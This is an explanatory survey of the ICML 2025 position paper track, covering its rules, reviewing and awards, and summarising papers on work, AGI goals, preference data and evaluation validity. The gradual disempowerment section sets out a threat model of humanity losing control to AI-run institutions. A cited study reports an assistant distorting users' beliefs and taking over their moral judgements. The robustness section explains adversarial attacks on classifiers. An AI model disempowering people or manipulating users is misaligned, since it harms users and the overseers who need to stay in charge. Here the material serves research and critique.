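# The ICML 2025 Position Paper Track and Its Arguments on AI Safety, Evaluation and Policy

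## What ICML 2025 asked of a position paper and how papers were judged

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest peer-reviewed conferences in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn from data. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so acceptance at ICML matters to a career much as a paper in a leading journal does in other fields. Most ICML papers report new research results and go through the main track. Since 2024 ICML has also run a track for position papers, which argue for a view about what should be done. The track's second edition took place in Vancouver in July 2025, with 73 papers on subjects ranging from AI regulation and the future of work to the statistics of model testing.

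The organisers of the 2024 conference explained the new track in a notice carried by the IEEE Information Theory Society. They wrote that, as the field had grown, many of its most important discussions were happening outside traditional technical papers. They wanted to bring those arguments into the conference and have them reviewed.

### What counted as a position

Wagstaff (2024), in *ICML 2025 Call for Position Papers (due Jan. 30, 2025)*, announced the second edition of the track on behalf of its two chairs, Kiri Wagstaff and Jerry Zhu. The call broadly distinguishes research papers, which report advances already made, from position papers, which argue about what should happen next, usually for the field as a whole. Arguments for or against a research direction qualified, but the chairs directed papers arguing for a particular algorithm to the main track.

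The call illustrates the difference with made-up titles. "Position: Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning" states a position. "Position: Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" only names a topic, and "Position: A Perspective on Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" has the same problem, because the reader still can't tell what the perspective is.

Authors had to state their position in the title after the word "Position:", in the abstract, and in bold type in the introduction. They also had to include an "Alternative Views" section that described and answered at least one viable opposing position, and the call ruled out strawmen. Two days before the deadline, the chairs clarified that this section belonged in the main body, not in an appendix. The main body was limited to eight pages, so the section left less room for the paper's own argument.

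ICML seems to have applied the title rule loosely. The list of accepted papers in *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), from the computer science bibliography dblp, includes "Position: Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment", which is hard to distinguish from the call's examples of bad titles.

Reviewers were to apply seven criteria, and agreement with the paper's position was explicitly not one of them. The paper had to take a clear position, support it with reasoning and with evidence "where appropriate", show that the topic was important, and be likely to start a useful discussion at ICML. It also had to deal with alternative views, be well written, and discuss the relevant literature and events.

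Most of this came from the track's first edition, which Wagstaff (2023) announced to the field's mailing list in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*. The wording changed only slightly, but some of the changes matter.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review criteria | Six | Seven, with alternative views as the addition |
| Examples of a position | Included a statement of concern about ICML's own procedures | Included a policy proposal instead |
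| Research arguments | For or against a "research priority" | For or against a "research direction", but not a particular algorithm or solution |
| Controversy | No mention | "Controversial topics are welcome" |
| AI safety in the topic list | Concerns of the AI ethics and "AI/AGI safety" communities | No such line; regulation and the ethics of research and deployment appeared |

AGI in the 2024 list stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The removal of that line may not mean much, because both lists were explicitly open-ended and the chairs rewrote much of the list at the same time, also dropping the limitations of language models and the spread of misinformation. Papers on AI safety were still accepted, including one on existential risk. The new entries do lean towards governance. Regulation received its own line, with licensing, disclosure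 and monitoring after deployment as examples, and "policy" replaced "research" as the first of the areas in which a paper could take a position.

### How reviewers scored a paper

The most detailed evidence on how reviewers judged papers is the 2024 review form, which ICML published in that year's instructions. Reviewers first said whether the paper stated a position. They then graded it from 1 to 4 on support, significance, discussion, presentation and context, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. Under the form's instructions, they were not to comment on whether they agreed with the position.

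A score of 10 required an outstanding and exceptionally clear argument about an urgent issue that affects "broader society or the world" and not just ICML. On the main-track form that year, a 10 went to "technically flawless" work with groundbreaking impact. A 1 meant that the position paper advocated no position and had perhaps been submitted to the wrong track. A badly written paper with several flawed arguments earned a 2, so it ranked above competent research that took no position.

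Between the extremes of the scale, scores depended on the issue about as much as on the argument. A 6 and a 7 both required a "solid argument", but a 6 was for a moderately important issue and a 7 for an important and unresolved one. An 8 required a strong argument about an issue not yet widely discussed. This limited how neutral the process could be, because a reviewer who thought some AI risk was imaginary could follow the instruction to ignore disagreement and still give the paper a low score because the issue seemed unimportant.

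No review form for the 2025 position track appears to be public. ICML's general reviewer page for 2025 has a form for research papers, which asks about proofs and experimental designs and uses a five-step recommendation scale from "strong accept" to "reject". The seven criteria in the call are therefore the best available guide to what reviewers of position papers considered that year.

According to the same page, reviewers worked from 13 February to 13 March, and authors could respond between 25 March and 8 April. Area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviewers and recommend a decision, conferred with them until 13 April, and authors heard the result on 1 May. ICML prohibited reviewers from using generative AI, including large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. Reviewers could not write reviews with these tools or paste any part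 of a submission into them. ICML (2025) explained in its answers to common questions that submissions are privileged information that should not go to outside services, and that the conference loses credibility if software writes the reviews, even if the software runs on the reviewer's own machine.

ICML published the reviews of accepted papers and the authors' replies. Reviews of rejected papers stayed private unless the authors chose to release them. Outsiders can therefore see how reviewers treated the accepted papers, but they cannot properly test whether reviewers rejected others because they disliked the conclusion.

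### Acceptances and awards

The track stayed about the same size while the conference grew. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 75 position papers and more than 2,600 main-track papers, and ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2025) counts 73 and 3,260. Accepted position papers were graded as orals, which were given a talk; spotlights, which were posters singled out for attention; or ordinary posters. dblp lists the 73 papers as 12 orals, 12 spotlights and 49 ordinary posters.

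According to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, 108 of the main track's 3,260 papers were orals, or about 3%, compared with 16% of position papers. We can't tell from the published figures whether the position papers were better or the organizers wanted to give more talks to work whose stated purpose is to start discussions.

The position track's acceptance rate for 2025 is uncertain because ICML does not seem to have released the number of submissions. The 2025 fact sheet gives only the main track's rate, which was 27%. When ICML introduced the position track in its 2024 general call for papers, it expected the two tracks to have similar acceptance rates. If that held in 2025, the 73 accepted position papers would imply roughly 270 submissions.

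In 2024, the track's first year, position papers competed with research papers for the general prizes and won two of the ten best paper awards, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024). In one, Dora Zhao and colleagues argued that people who build datasets should measure diversity instead of just claiming it. In the other, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini questioned whether training on public web data protects privacy. Their title began "Position: Considerations for", which would have fit the 2025 rule poorly.

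ICML gave position papers their own award in 2025. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) lists two winning papers, both orals. One, by Sanchaita Hazra and colleagues, is on AI safety and the future of work, and the other, by Jaeho Kim, Yunseok Lee and Seulki Lee, is on peer review. How the judges chose them does not appear to be public.

### The prize-winning paper on peer review

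One of the two prizes went to a paper about conference procedures, although the chairs had just removed complaints about ICML's procedures from their examples of a position. The paper fitted the call because the examples still included recommendations for changing "how we conduct and evaluate research".

*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) starts with the growth in submissions. Most major AI conferences passed 10,000 submissions by 2025, and one of them, ICLR, grew by 59.8% in a single year. The paper blames authors, reviewers and conferences for what it regards as declining reviews. Authors submit too much, partly because their careers depend on publications and partly because LLMs make writing easier, and some send in unfinished work just to collect comments. Reviewers face no penalty for carelessness, even though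 a careless review may get a paper rejected. Conferences ask for a great deal of unpaid work and offer little recognition for it.

Kim and his co-authors think that reforming the review process can do nothing about the first problem and cannot stop the field from changing faster than reviewers can follow. Their evidence for this pace of change is modest. On average, three or four of the top 20 keywords at a major conference (17%) change each year. They direct their remedies at reviewers and conferences.

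At present authors receive complete reviews, scores included, all at once. Under the proposal they would arrive in two stages:

1. Authors first see only the summary of their paper, its strengths and the reviewer's questions.
2. They rate how well the reviewer understood the paper, and whether the questions show careful reading. They can also flag a review that looks machine-written, using an LLM-generated review supplied by the conference for comparison.
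3. The conference then releases the weaknesses and the scores. Authors can no longer change their ratings.

The order is meant to prevent authors from taking revenge for negative reviews. Kim and colleagues cite a study of the 2022 reviews at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, in which authors were more likely to call a review helpful if it recommended acceptance. The same study found that people rate longer reviews more highly even when the extra length adds no information, so the proposal also caps the length of the first stage. Area chairs would see both the rating for the current paper and the reviewer's average across all the papers they reviewed, which reduces the effect of one angry author. Reviewers with persistently low averages could lose the right to review or even to submit. The computer vision conference CVPR imposed a similar sanction in 2025, when it rejected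 19 papers because each had an author whom area chairs had judged "highly irresponsible" as a reviewer.

Authors would rate a review's summary, strengths and questions, but nobody would rate the weaknesses and the score, which usually decide whether a paper is accepted. A reviewer could summarise a paper faithfully, get a good rating, and still reject the paper for a bad reason. The comparison review would also require a conference to feed every submission to an LLM, and ICML's first reason for its ban was that submissions should not go to outside AI services. Running a model on the conference's own computers would avoid that objection.

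The second half of the proposal is about rewarding reviewers. Of the fourteen major AI conferences that Kim and colleagues examined, ten name their outstanding reviewers on a website, where few people look, and only four offered any compensation, typically a waived registration fee. They would add badges for the top 10% and top 30% of reviewers to academic profiles, based partly on the author ratings. They also propose a "reviewer impact score", which would apply the h-index, a common measure of how often an author's papers are cited, to the papers a person has reviewed. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a reviewer would gain a lot from happening to receive papers on a fashionable topic but little from correctly stopping a flawed one.

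The paper's Alternative Views section lists three objections. The first is that conferences already handle more than 10,000 submissions, and the supply of reviewers grows with the field. The second is that nobody has shown that reviews are getting worse, and the complaints may come from a vocal minority whose papers were rejected. The third is that reviewers who dislike being rated may refuse to serve.

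The paper answers the first objection by arguing that more reviewers does not mean equally good reviewers, and that the rewards should make up for any trouble with recruitment. It answers the second by saying that a lack of evidence for decline is equally a lack of evidence that standards have held. That is fair, but it concedes a good deal for a paper with "crisis" in its title. Its strongest evidence comes from experiments in 2014 and 2021, when NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent groups of reviewers. The paper reports that 16 to 23% of the papers could have been accepted or rejected depending on the group. This shows that review is noisy, which is a good reason to want better reviews, but it does not show that quality has fallen. The paper calls for large surveys first and then a pilot in a small track or workshop.

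Reviewers might also game a reward system. In an AIhub interview, *#ICML2025 outstanding position paper* (2025), Kim acknowledged a "strong potential" for reviewers to write overly positive reviews to earn rewards, and said the group was still looking for solutions.

NeurIPS tried something partly similar in its 2025 position paper track. According to NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track*, authors could report concerns about the quality of their reviews in a survey. But the survey replaced the usual rebuttal, and it opened only after the reviews had gone out, so it lacked the two-stage release that is supposed to keep ratings honest. *Want Better ML Reviews?*, a 2026 ICML position paper, continued the argument over incentives by proposing a currency of points that reviewers could earn.

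### How the format changed after 2025

The NeurIPS track was inspired by ICML's, as its chairs acknowledged, but it was far more selective. Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, reported 657 submissions, of which they rejected 140 before review. Many of these were what they called "semi-technical" papers, which generally argued that the community should adopt the authors' own method. After withdrawals, 496 papers remained, and NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of them, about 8%. The organisers wanted to give a few papers a lot of attention, but conceded that this had raised concerns about exclusivity and a narrow range of viewpoints.

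Around 35% of the reviewers were unresponsive, NeurIPS (2026) later disclosed, a problem Kim and his co-authors would recognise. The resulting delays made some authors miss the deadlines of other conferences. For 2026 the track brought back discussion between authors and reviewers. It also joined a scheme under which people who fail to review on time can have the reviews of their own papers withheld. This is a penalty, whereas Kim and his co-authors had hoped to improve reviewing largely through rewards. The organisers also decided to give more weight to how well authors argue a position, and not just to how much discussion it might provoke.

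ICML made a similar shift in its 2026 call, which required a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives" and discouraged "nontechnical papers that promote unsupported opinion". An eighth criterion was a call to action, so that readers would know who should take which steps. The Alternative Views section was still compulsory, but stating the position in the abstract and in bold type was now only advised. Falsifiability makes more sense as a requirement for a paper's factual premises than for its claims about what people should do, which no experiment can refute. For instance, a pilot could show that two-stage release does not improve reviews, and the case for it would then fail.

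Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 award procedure in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*. Area chairs nominated papers, and the two track chairs, Dale Schuurmans and Jerry Zhu, read all of them independently and ranked them almost identically. They gave the award to Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann for *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, and an honourable mention to a paper arguing that research on deepfakes neglects the victims of AI-generated intimate images.

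Developers use alignment methods to make AI models behave as intended and to prevent harmful output. Ball and Hackemann argue that the same methods can be used for censorship and manipulation, and they match current methods to possible and actual cases of misuse. They say the danger grows as the methods improve, because a model that follows its developer's wishes more exactly is more useful to a developer who wants to control what people can find out. The chairs praised the paper's real-world evidence and its challenge to the assumption that alignment researchers are a force for good. The paper proposes limiting misuse, and its evidence does not show that alignment research does more harm than good.

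## What AI safety should protect

Researchers do not agree on what "AI safety" covers. Some use the term for preventing catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a takeover by AI systems that nobody can stop. Others include everyday failures and deliberate misuse. Several papers at ICML 2025 proposed changing what the term covers, with concerns ranging from workers' wages to human influence over the state. One paper objected to the goal that many AI researchers are working towards, and another to a mathematical guarantee that offers less protection than it seems to.

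### Work as a safety issue

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) won one of the track's two prizes for *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*. Their first premise is that safety research has become too narrow. They say the field concentrates on harmful outputs, manipulation and existential risk, and suggest that the greatest immediate danger may be to "human agency and economic dignity in the workforce". They illustrate this with examples of safety research but do not measure how the field divides its effort. Their review of related work lists several economic studies of AI and jobs, so any neglect is by safety researchers and not by researchers in general.

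The next premise is that AI harms livelihoods over time. Hazra and colleagues start from two theories of saving. Under the life-cycle hypothesis, people save while working so that they can live about as well in retirement. Under the permanent income hypothesis, they spend according to their expected long-run earnings. Both theories work best when people can roughly foresee their earnings. If AI brings mid-life retraining and more gig work, people at risk will save more as a precaution and base their spending on this month's pay. Hazra and colleagues call the accumulating harm to society from hasty AI deployment "technical debt", a programmers' term for the extra work that quick fixes create later.

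For evidence, the paper cites a study of online freelancing by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu. After the release of ChatGPT, job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. AI seems to have reduced demand for this work, but clients can drop freelancers more easily than firms can dismiss employees, and fewer posts do not necessarily mean fewer people in work. The figures also date from 2024, so they reflect the effects of far weaker models than current ones. The study does not test the claim about saving.

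Hazra and colleagues also expect AI to widen inequality. When a model can supply a skill that used to be scarce, the skill loses value and workers who have it lose bargaining power, while investors keep their returns. Poorer countries, which have fewer data centres and less training data, end up buying AI that others build. Hazra and colleagues add that automation favours high-skilled workers over low-skilled ones, but their own sources suggest otherwise. Felten, Raj and Seamans found that better-paid occupations were more exposed to language models, and Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that even high-performing freelancers lost out. Exposure doesn't necessarily mean displacement. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant worked 55.8% faster, which could lead a company to employ fewer programmers or to write more software.

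The last main premise is that closed AI developers behave like rent-seekers. Rent-seeking means gaining income through political or legal influence, such as lobbying for a favourable rule, at society's expense. The paper points to lobbying, the hoarding of training data, expensive patents, and government subsidies and security contracts. Lobbying fits the definition well, but keeping a model secret does not by itself, because a company needs no political favour to do so. Training on pirated books may be unfair or illegal, but it becomes rent-seeking only when developers press governments to allow it. The paper also says that DeepSeek, a fairly new Chinese company, had overtaken OpenAI's best model, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of monopoly.

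### The remedies and the objections to them

Hazra and colleagues want governments to modernise unemployment insurance, strengthen social safety nets and retrain workers. For writers and artists, they propose collective licensing. At present a developer would have to negotiate with millions of copyright holders, so risking a lawsuit may be cheaper. Under a collective licence, a single body would grant permission for many works at once and share out the fees. They point to a way of dividing the fees based on the Shapley value from game theory. It measures how much a work improves the result, averaged over every order in which the works could have been added to the training data, and the owner is paid according to that average. The publisher HarperCollins had arranged for authors to receive a single, non-negotiable payment of $2,500 per book, which Hazra and colleagues consider too little.

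The paper uses "pro-worker governance" to mean giving workers a real say in how companies and governments use AI. It cites the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, which has bargained over AI in scriptwriting, as a model. It also recommends mandatory watermarks on AI-generated content, and open data and open model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to reduce the power of large companies.

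These remedies don't fit together as well as the paper suggests. Licensing would pay a novelist whose books trained a model, but not a nurse or call-centre worker who loses a job to it. Open weights might weaken the largest developers while making automation cheaper for every employer. Workers who lobby for royalties are also seeking income through the law. That is rent-seeking unless society as a whole benefits, and the paper would have to show that it does.

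The Alternative Views section describes three objections but answers only one, which was all that ICML required. The unanswered objection about markets is serious. The Industrial Revolution and the spread of computers destroyed many jobs and created many others, and heavy regulation could slow the creation of new ones. Elsewhere the paper begins to reply by arguing that generative AI automates complex mental work in several sectors and moves faster than society can adapt. But a drop in freelance posts cannot confirm that prediction about speed. The paper also does not answer the view that developers should build in human control because labour policy would soon be out of date.

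The paper answers the objection that safety should deal only with catastrophic risks. It borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, and "accumulative" risks, where smaller harms build up until society can no longer absorb a shock. Declining prosperity could be one of those smaller harms. In the same passage, the authors call their position "balanced" and ask for additional attention to work, which is a more modest request than the title's "prioritize".

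A sceptic could still object that this is labour policy rather than AI safety. Governments and unions would have to carry out most of the remedies, and machine learning researchers have no special expertise in unemployment insurance. The case for calling it safety is stronger if people who lose their work also lose control over how society is run. Hazra and colleagues rely on another paper from the same track for that claim.

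### Losing influence without a takeover

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever seizes power. People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly, because institutions cannot function without them. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, but it would no longer have to if AI could do their work.

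In the economy, people would first lose jobs and then lose their part in business decisions. In culture, AI systems would produce more of what people read and watch, and might learn to exploit human weaknesses. The state could come to depend on an AI-run administration that is efficient but gives citizens little say. All of this could happen without anyone intending it, simply because each company or ministry adopts whatever works better.

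Kulveit and colleagues think these losses reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. Suppose companies run mostly by AI come to earn most of a country's income. They can pay for more media and lobbying, which makes voters and officials friendlier to automation, and new laws then allow the companies to automate further. Meanwhile, people are less able to resist because they have less money and fewer indispensable jobs. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues consider the process effectively irreversible and call it an existential catastrophe, even though everyone might survive it.

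People can still own things without working. Retirees live on savings, and the shareholders of an AI-run company would still receive its profits and could replace its managers. AI could therefore concentrate power in the hands of some humans without taking it from humanity as a whole, but this would not help people who own nothing. Owners also depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and a state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to do so.

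Some of the disagreement is about the word "existential". A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls gradual disempowerment a problem but not an existential threat by itself. The commenter uses a standard that excludes many disasters, arguing that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if a billionaire with obedient AI systems killed almost everyone else.

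Another reply is that people with reliable AI advisers could ask them what is likely to happen and how to change it. But even with that advice, a company that slows down to keep people in charge may lose to a competitor that doesn't. The reply also depends on people objecting when they notice their judgement getting worse, and some evidence suggests they may not.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Two of its authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, take over their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users had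 Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and some users later regretted sending messages it had drafted.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kinds of people leaving ratings may have changed. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A study of single chats cannot show that a society is losing control of its institutions, but the ratings matter for the argument because consumer choice will not correct the problem if users like these conversations.

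Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In Jedlička's view, people interpret new technologies, organise for or against them and sometimes reverse a trend. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end. But workers' resistance has often depended on strikes, and a strike achieves little if the employer no longer needs the strikers. Jedlička's alternative is not especially reassuring either, since it includes the possibility that the mere expectation of very advanced AI sets off major social conflict.

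### How the two papers differ

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 risk analysis, shows how the two concerns can be connected. It describes a path to gradual loss of control in which AI displaces workers, who then cannot afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met.

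That might address many of the concerns in the paper on work, but not the larger fear about disempowerment. If AI did all the work in a country and the state paid everyone a generous income, the poverty and insecurity that Hazra and colleagues describe would be gone, though they would still object to the loss of meaningful work. Kulveit and colleagues would think the country could be in serious danger, because its citizens would live on payments from a state that doesn't need them.

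The two papers also differ in time scale. Hazra and colleagues describe harm that has already begun and that governments could reduce with familiar policies. Kulveit and colleagues describe a longer process whose worst feature is that people could not undo it. Their claim is harder to test and to act on. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours calls the problem potentially very important but admits that possible solutions are unclear. Evidence of job losses would directly support the paper on work. It would support the paper on disempowerment only if the people who lost their jobs also lost political influence. High unemployment can make voters more powerful for a while, because politicians start competing for them.

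### Whether AGI is the right goal

Hazra and colleagues blame part of the push to automate on the industry's desire for AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should give up that goal. They name six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. People who use the term appear to agree even though they mean different things by it. The term is so loosely defined that nobody can test claims about it, which encourages bad science. It also makes choices about values look purely technical. The field can adopt goals because of money or luck, and the promise of a general system lets developers put off deciding what it is for. A race that requires enormous computing power also excludes most communities and academic disciplines from setting the goals.

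The paper's best example is OpenAI, whose public definition of AGI refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports the paper cites, an agreement with Microsoft instead set the threshold at systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing a variety of specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. For instance, computing power could go to several research approaches instead of mainly to AGI. In their Alternative Views section, they consider whether a better definition of AGI would be enough, and take seriously a proposal to divide AGI into levels, like the levels of automation in self-driving cars. They concede that they cannot rule out such solutions, but argue that people want AGI as a goal largely because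 it unifies the field, that this unity conflicts with having many goals, and that the term attracts hype however carefully researchers define it.

The paper's argument is stronger against the term "AGI" than against the ambition to build it. A laboratory could drop the term, list fifty specific abilities and build much the same system. If the field insists on a single goal, the paper proposes supporting and benefiting human beings. Almost everyone can agree with that goal because it leaves open who benefits and how, so it risks the same illusion of consensus. The paper partly addresses this by calling for democratic procedures to decide what counts as a benefit.

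### Whose preferences the data record

Benefiting people requires finding out what they want. Developers commonly show people two answers from a model, ask which is better and train the model to produce answers like the preferred one. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have concentrated on the training algorithms and paid too little attention to these comparisons.

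They re-examined part of a widely used Anthropic dataset and looked at why people's judgements were unreliable. The percentages below cover only the problematic examples in their sample.

| Source of unreliability | Annotators disagreed | Annotators agreed both answers were bad |
|---|---|---|
| Clear labelling mistake | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
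| Same criteria, different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Both answers harmful | 0% | 39% |
| Both answers wrong or irrelevant | 4% | 36% |

In one example, a user asks for help with robbing a neighbour's house, and both answers offer advice. The original annotator had to pick one, so the dataset records a harmful answer as the preferred one. Yeh and colleagues propose letting annotators answer "both are bad", which would be an easy improvement. They also recommend more diverse annotators and questions, and regular new surveys, because values change. Using AI as the judge does not remove the problem. When two answers differed only slightly, GPT-4 could choose each about half the time over repeated trials.

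A riskier proposal in the paper is to have several reward models, which predict human preferences, check the labels so that developers can filter out examples with low agreement. In earlier work by some of the same authors, models trained on data cleaned this way performed better. But according to the table, only 2% of the disagreements came from clear mistakes. Most arose because people wanted different things, and filtering them out as noise could remove the minority views that the paper says the data should include.

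### What a robustness certificate guarantees

An attacker can fool even a model trained on good data. An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a model give a different answer. Ordinary defences tend to work only until someone invents a new attack. Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that users are likely to misunderstand what the guarantee covers.

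Take a model that classifies photos of road signs, and a common method called randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise to each, and lets the model vote on the copies. It then calculates a radius:

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which turns each share into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.5 and "stop sign" wins by 90% to 10%. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With high statistical confidence, no change to the photo smaller than 0.64 will alter the answer, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

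Suppose an attacker has already altered the photo by a distance of 1.5, and the model votes "speed limit" by 90% to 10%. The formula again gives 0.64. This certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the wrong answer is stable. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label with an expected vote of 75%. With the same noise, and 25% for the runner-up, every photo would receive a radius of about 0.34, whatever it shows.

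How distance is measured also matters. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every value by only 0.012, about three steps on the usual 255-step scale, the total Euclidean distance is 0.67 and the altered image lies outside the certified region. The attack might still fail, but the certificate no longer rules it out. Certificates can even help attackers who can see them, by showing where searching for adversarial examples is useless.

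The paper's Alternative Views section considers the argument that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates can improve security but fear that the word "guarantee" will make users complacent. They offer no study of users misled in this way, and they call for research on how people understand such claims. The partial protection is also worth having, because if the original photo is clean and the model has classified it correctly, an attacker needs a change of at least 0.64 to fool it. Researchers in a laboratory can check that condition because they know the correct label, but a car photographing an unfamiliar sign has no correct label to check against.

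## When an AI evaluation measures what it claims to measure

A robustness certificate can be mathematically correct even when the model's answer is wrong, and a test score can be similarly misleading. A model may answer 90% of the questions on a medical exam correctly and still be poor at diagnosing patients. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities such as intelligence and depression, which can't be measured directly. Several papers at ICML 2025 address this problem or other reasons why a score may mean less than it seems to.

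### From a broad concept to a score

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) argues that people who test AI systems face a problem that social scientists have worked on for over fifty years. A researcher comparing how democratic two countries are must first decide what counts as democracy. AI researchers often skip that step and go straight from a word like "stereotype" to a set of test items.

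Wallach and her co-authors adapt a four-level framework from political science. Their running example is a test for text that demeans social groups.

1. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition. The researchers choose certain groups, such as women and people over 40, and list the language patterns that count, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease.
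3. The *measurement instruments* are the tools for counting those patterns, such as instructions for human annotators and a rule for adding up their counts.
4. The *measurements* are the numbers that result when someone applies the tools to a sample of the system's output.

Keeping the second and third levels apart lets more people take part. A disabled person with no technical training could point out that the definition leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", but would struggle to spot that omission by reading a classifier's code. If instead a bug drops one pattern from the total, the definition may be fine, and a programmer has to find the mistake.

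The framework comes with seven ways to check validity:

| Type of validity | What it would mean for the demeaning-text test |
|---|---|
| Face | The definition and the counts look reasonable |
| Content | The patterns cover the important forms of demeaning text and nothing else |
| Convergent | The counts resemble those from another, validated tool |
| Discriminant | The counts differ from measures of text that is only hostile or negative |
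| Predictive | The counts predict something outside the definition, such as whether the user's prompt mentioned the group |
| Hypothesis | The counts confirm a known fact, for instance that demeaning text causes complaints |
| Consequential | Using the counts has acceptable effects and does not, say, censor people writing about their own lives |

Checks like these have exposed problems in tests of mathematical reasoning. Wallach and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scored higher on problems whose numbers appeared more often in the training data. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because a model that can reason about numbers should also handle rare ones.

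Their Alternative Views section answers objections they have heard in conversation, including that current tests "kind of work" and that nobody has time to talk to social scientists. They concede that getting the field to adopt the framework would take a lot of work and that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough. In their example, every pattern counts equally, so three mild insults outweigh one call to treat people like animals. The framework helps people locate where to debate that weighting, but it can't determine which weighting is right.

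Conferences could push authors to do more of this checking. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists 22 concerns about AI testing and compares them with the checklists that authors complete for NeurIPS and ACL, the main organisation for research on language processing. Neither checklist has a targeted question for 14 of the 22 concerns.

### Medical exams and hospital records

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) apply such checks to one popular benchmark. They looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs from the previous five years and found that 60% of the studies relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, which takes its multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Examiners have refined that exam over decades by watching how people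 perform, so a good score is some evidence of a human candidate's readiness to practise. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume the same of an LLM's score.

To find out, they took the correct answer to each MedQA question, which was either a drug or a diagnosis. For each answer, they found ten notes by doctors at a large academic medical centre that included the same drug or diagnosis in the patient's plan, and tested the models on those cases. They calculated plain accuracy and also α, a model's accuracy on only the hospital cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly. If the exam predicted practice perfectly, α would be close to 1.

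| Model | MedQA accuracy | Hospital accuracy | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Llama 3 came sixth of seven on the MedQA exam and first on the hospital cases. The correlation between the two is roughly zero across these seven models, though the paper describes it as modest. Seven models are too few to establish much, but a hospital that picked its model by MedQA score would have chosen badly here.

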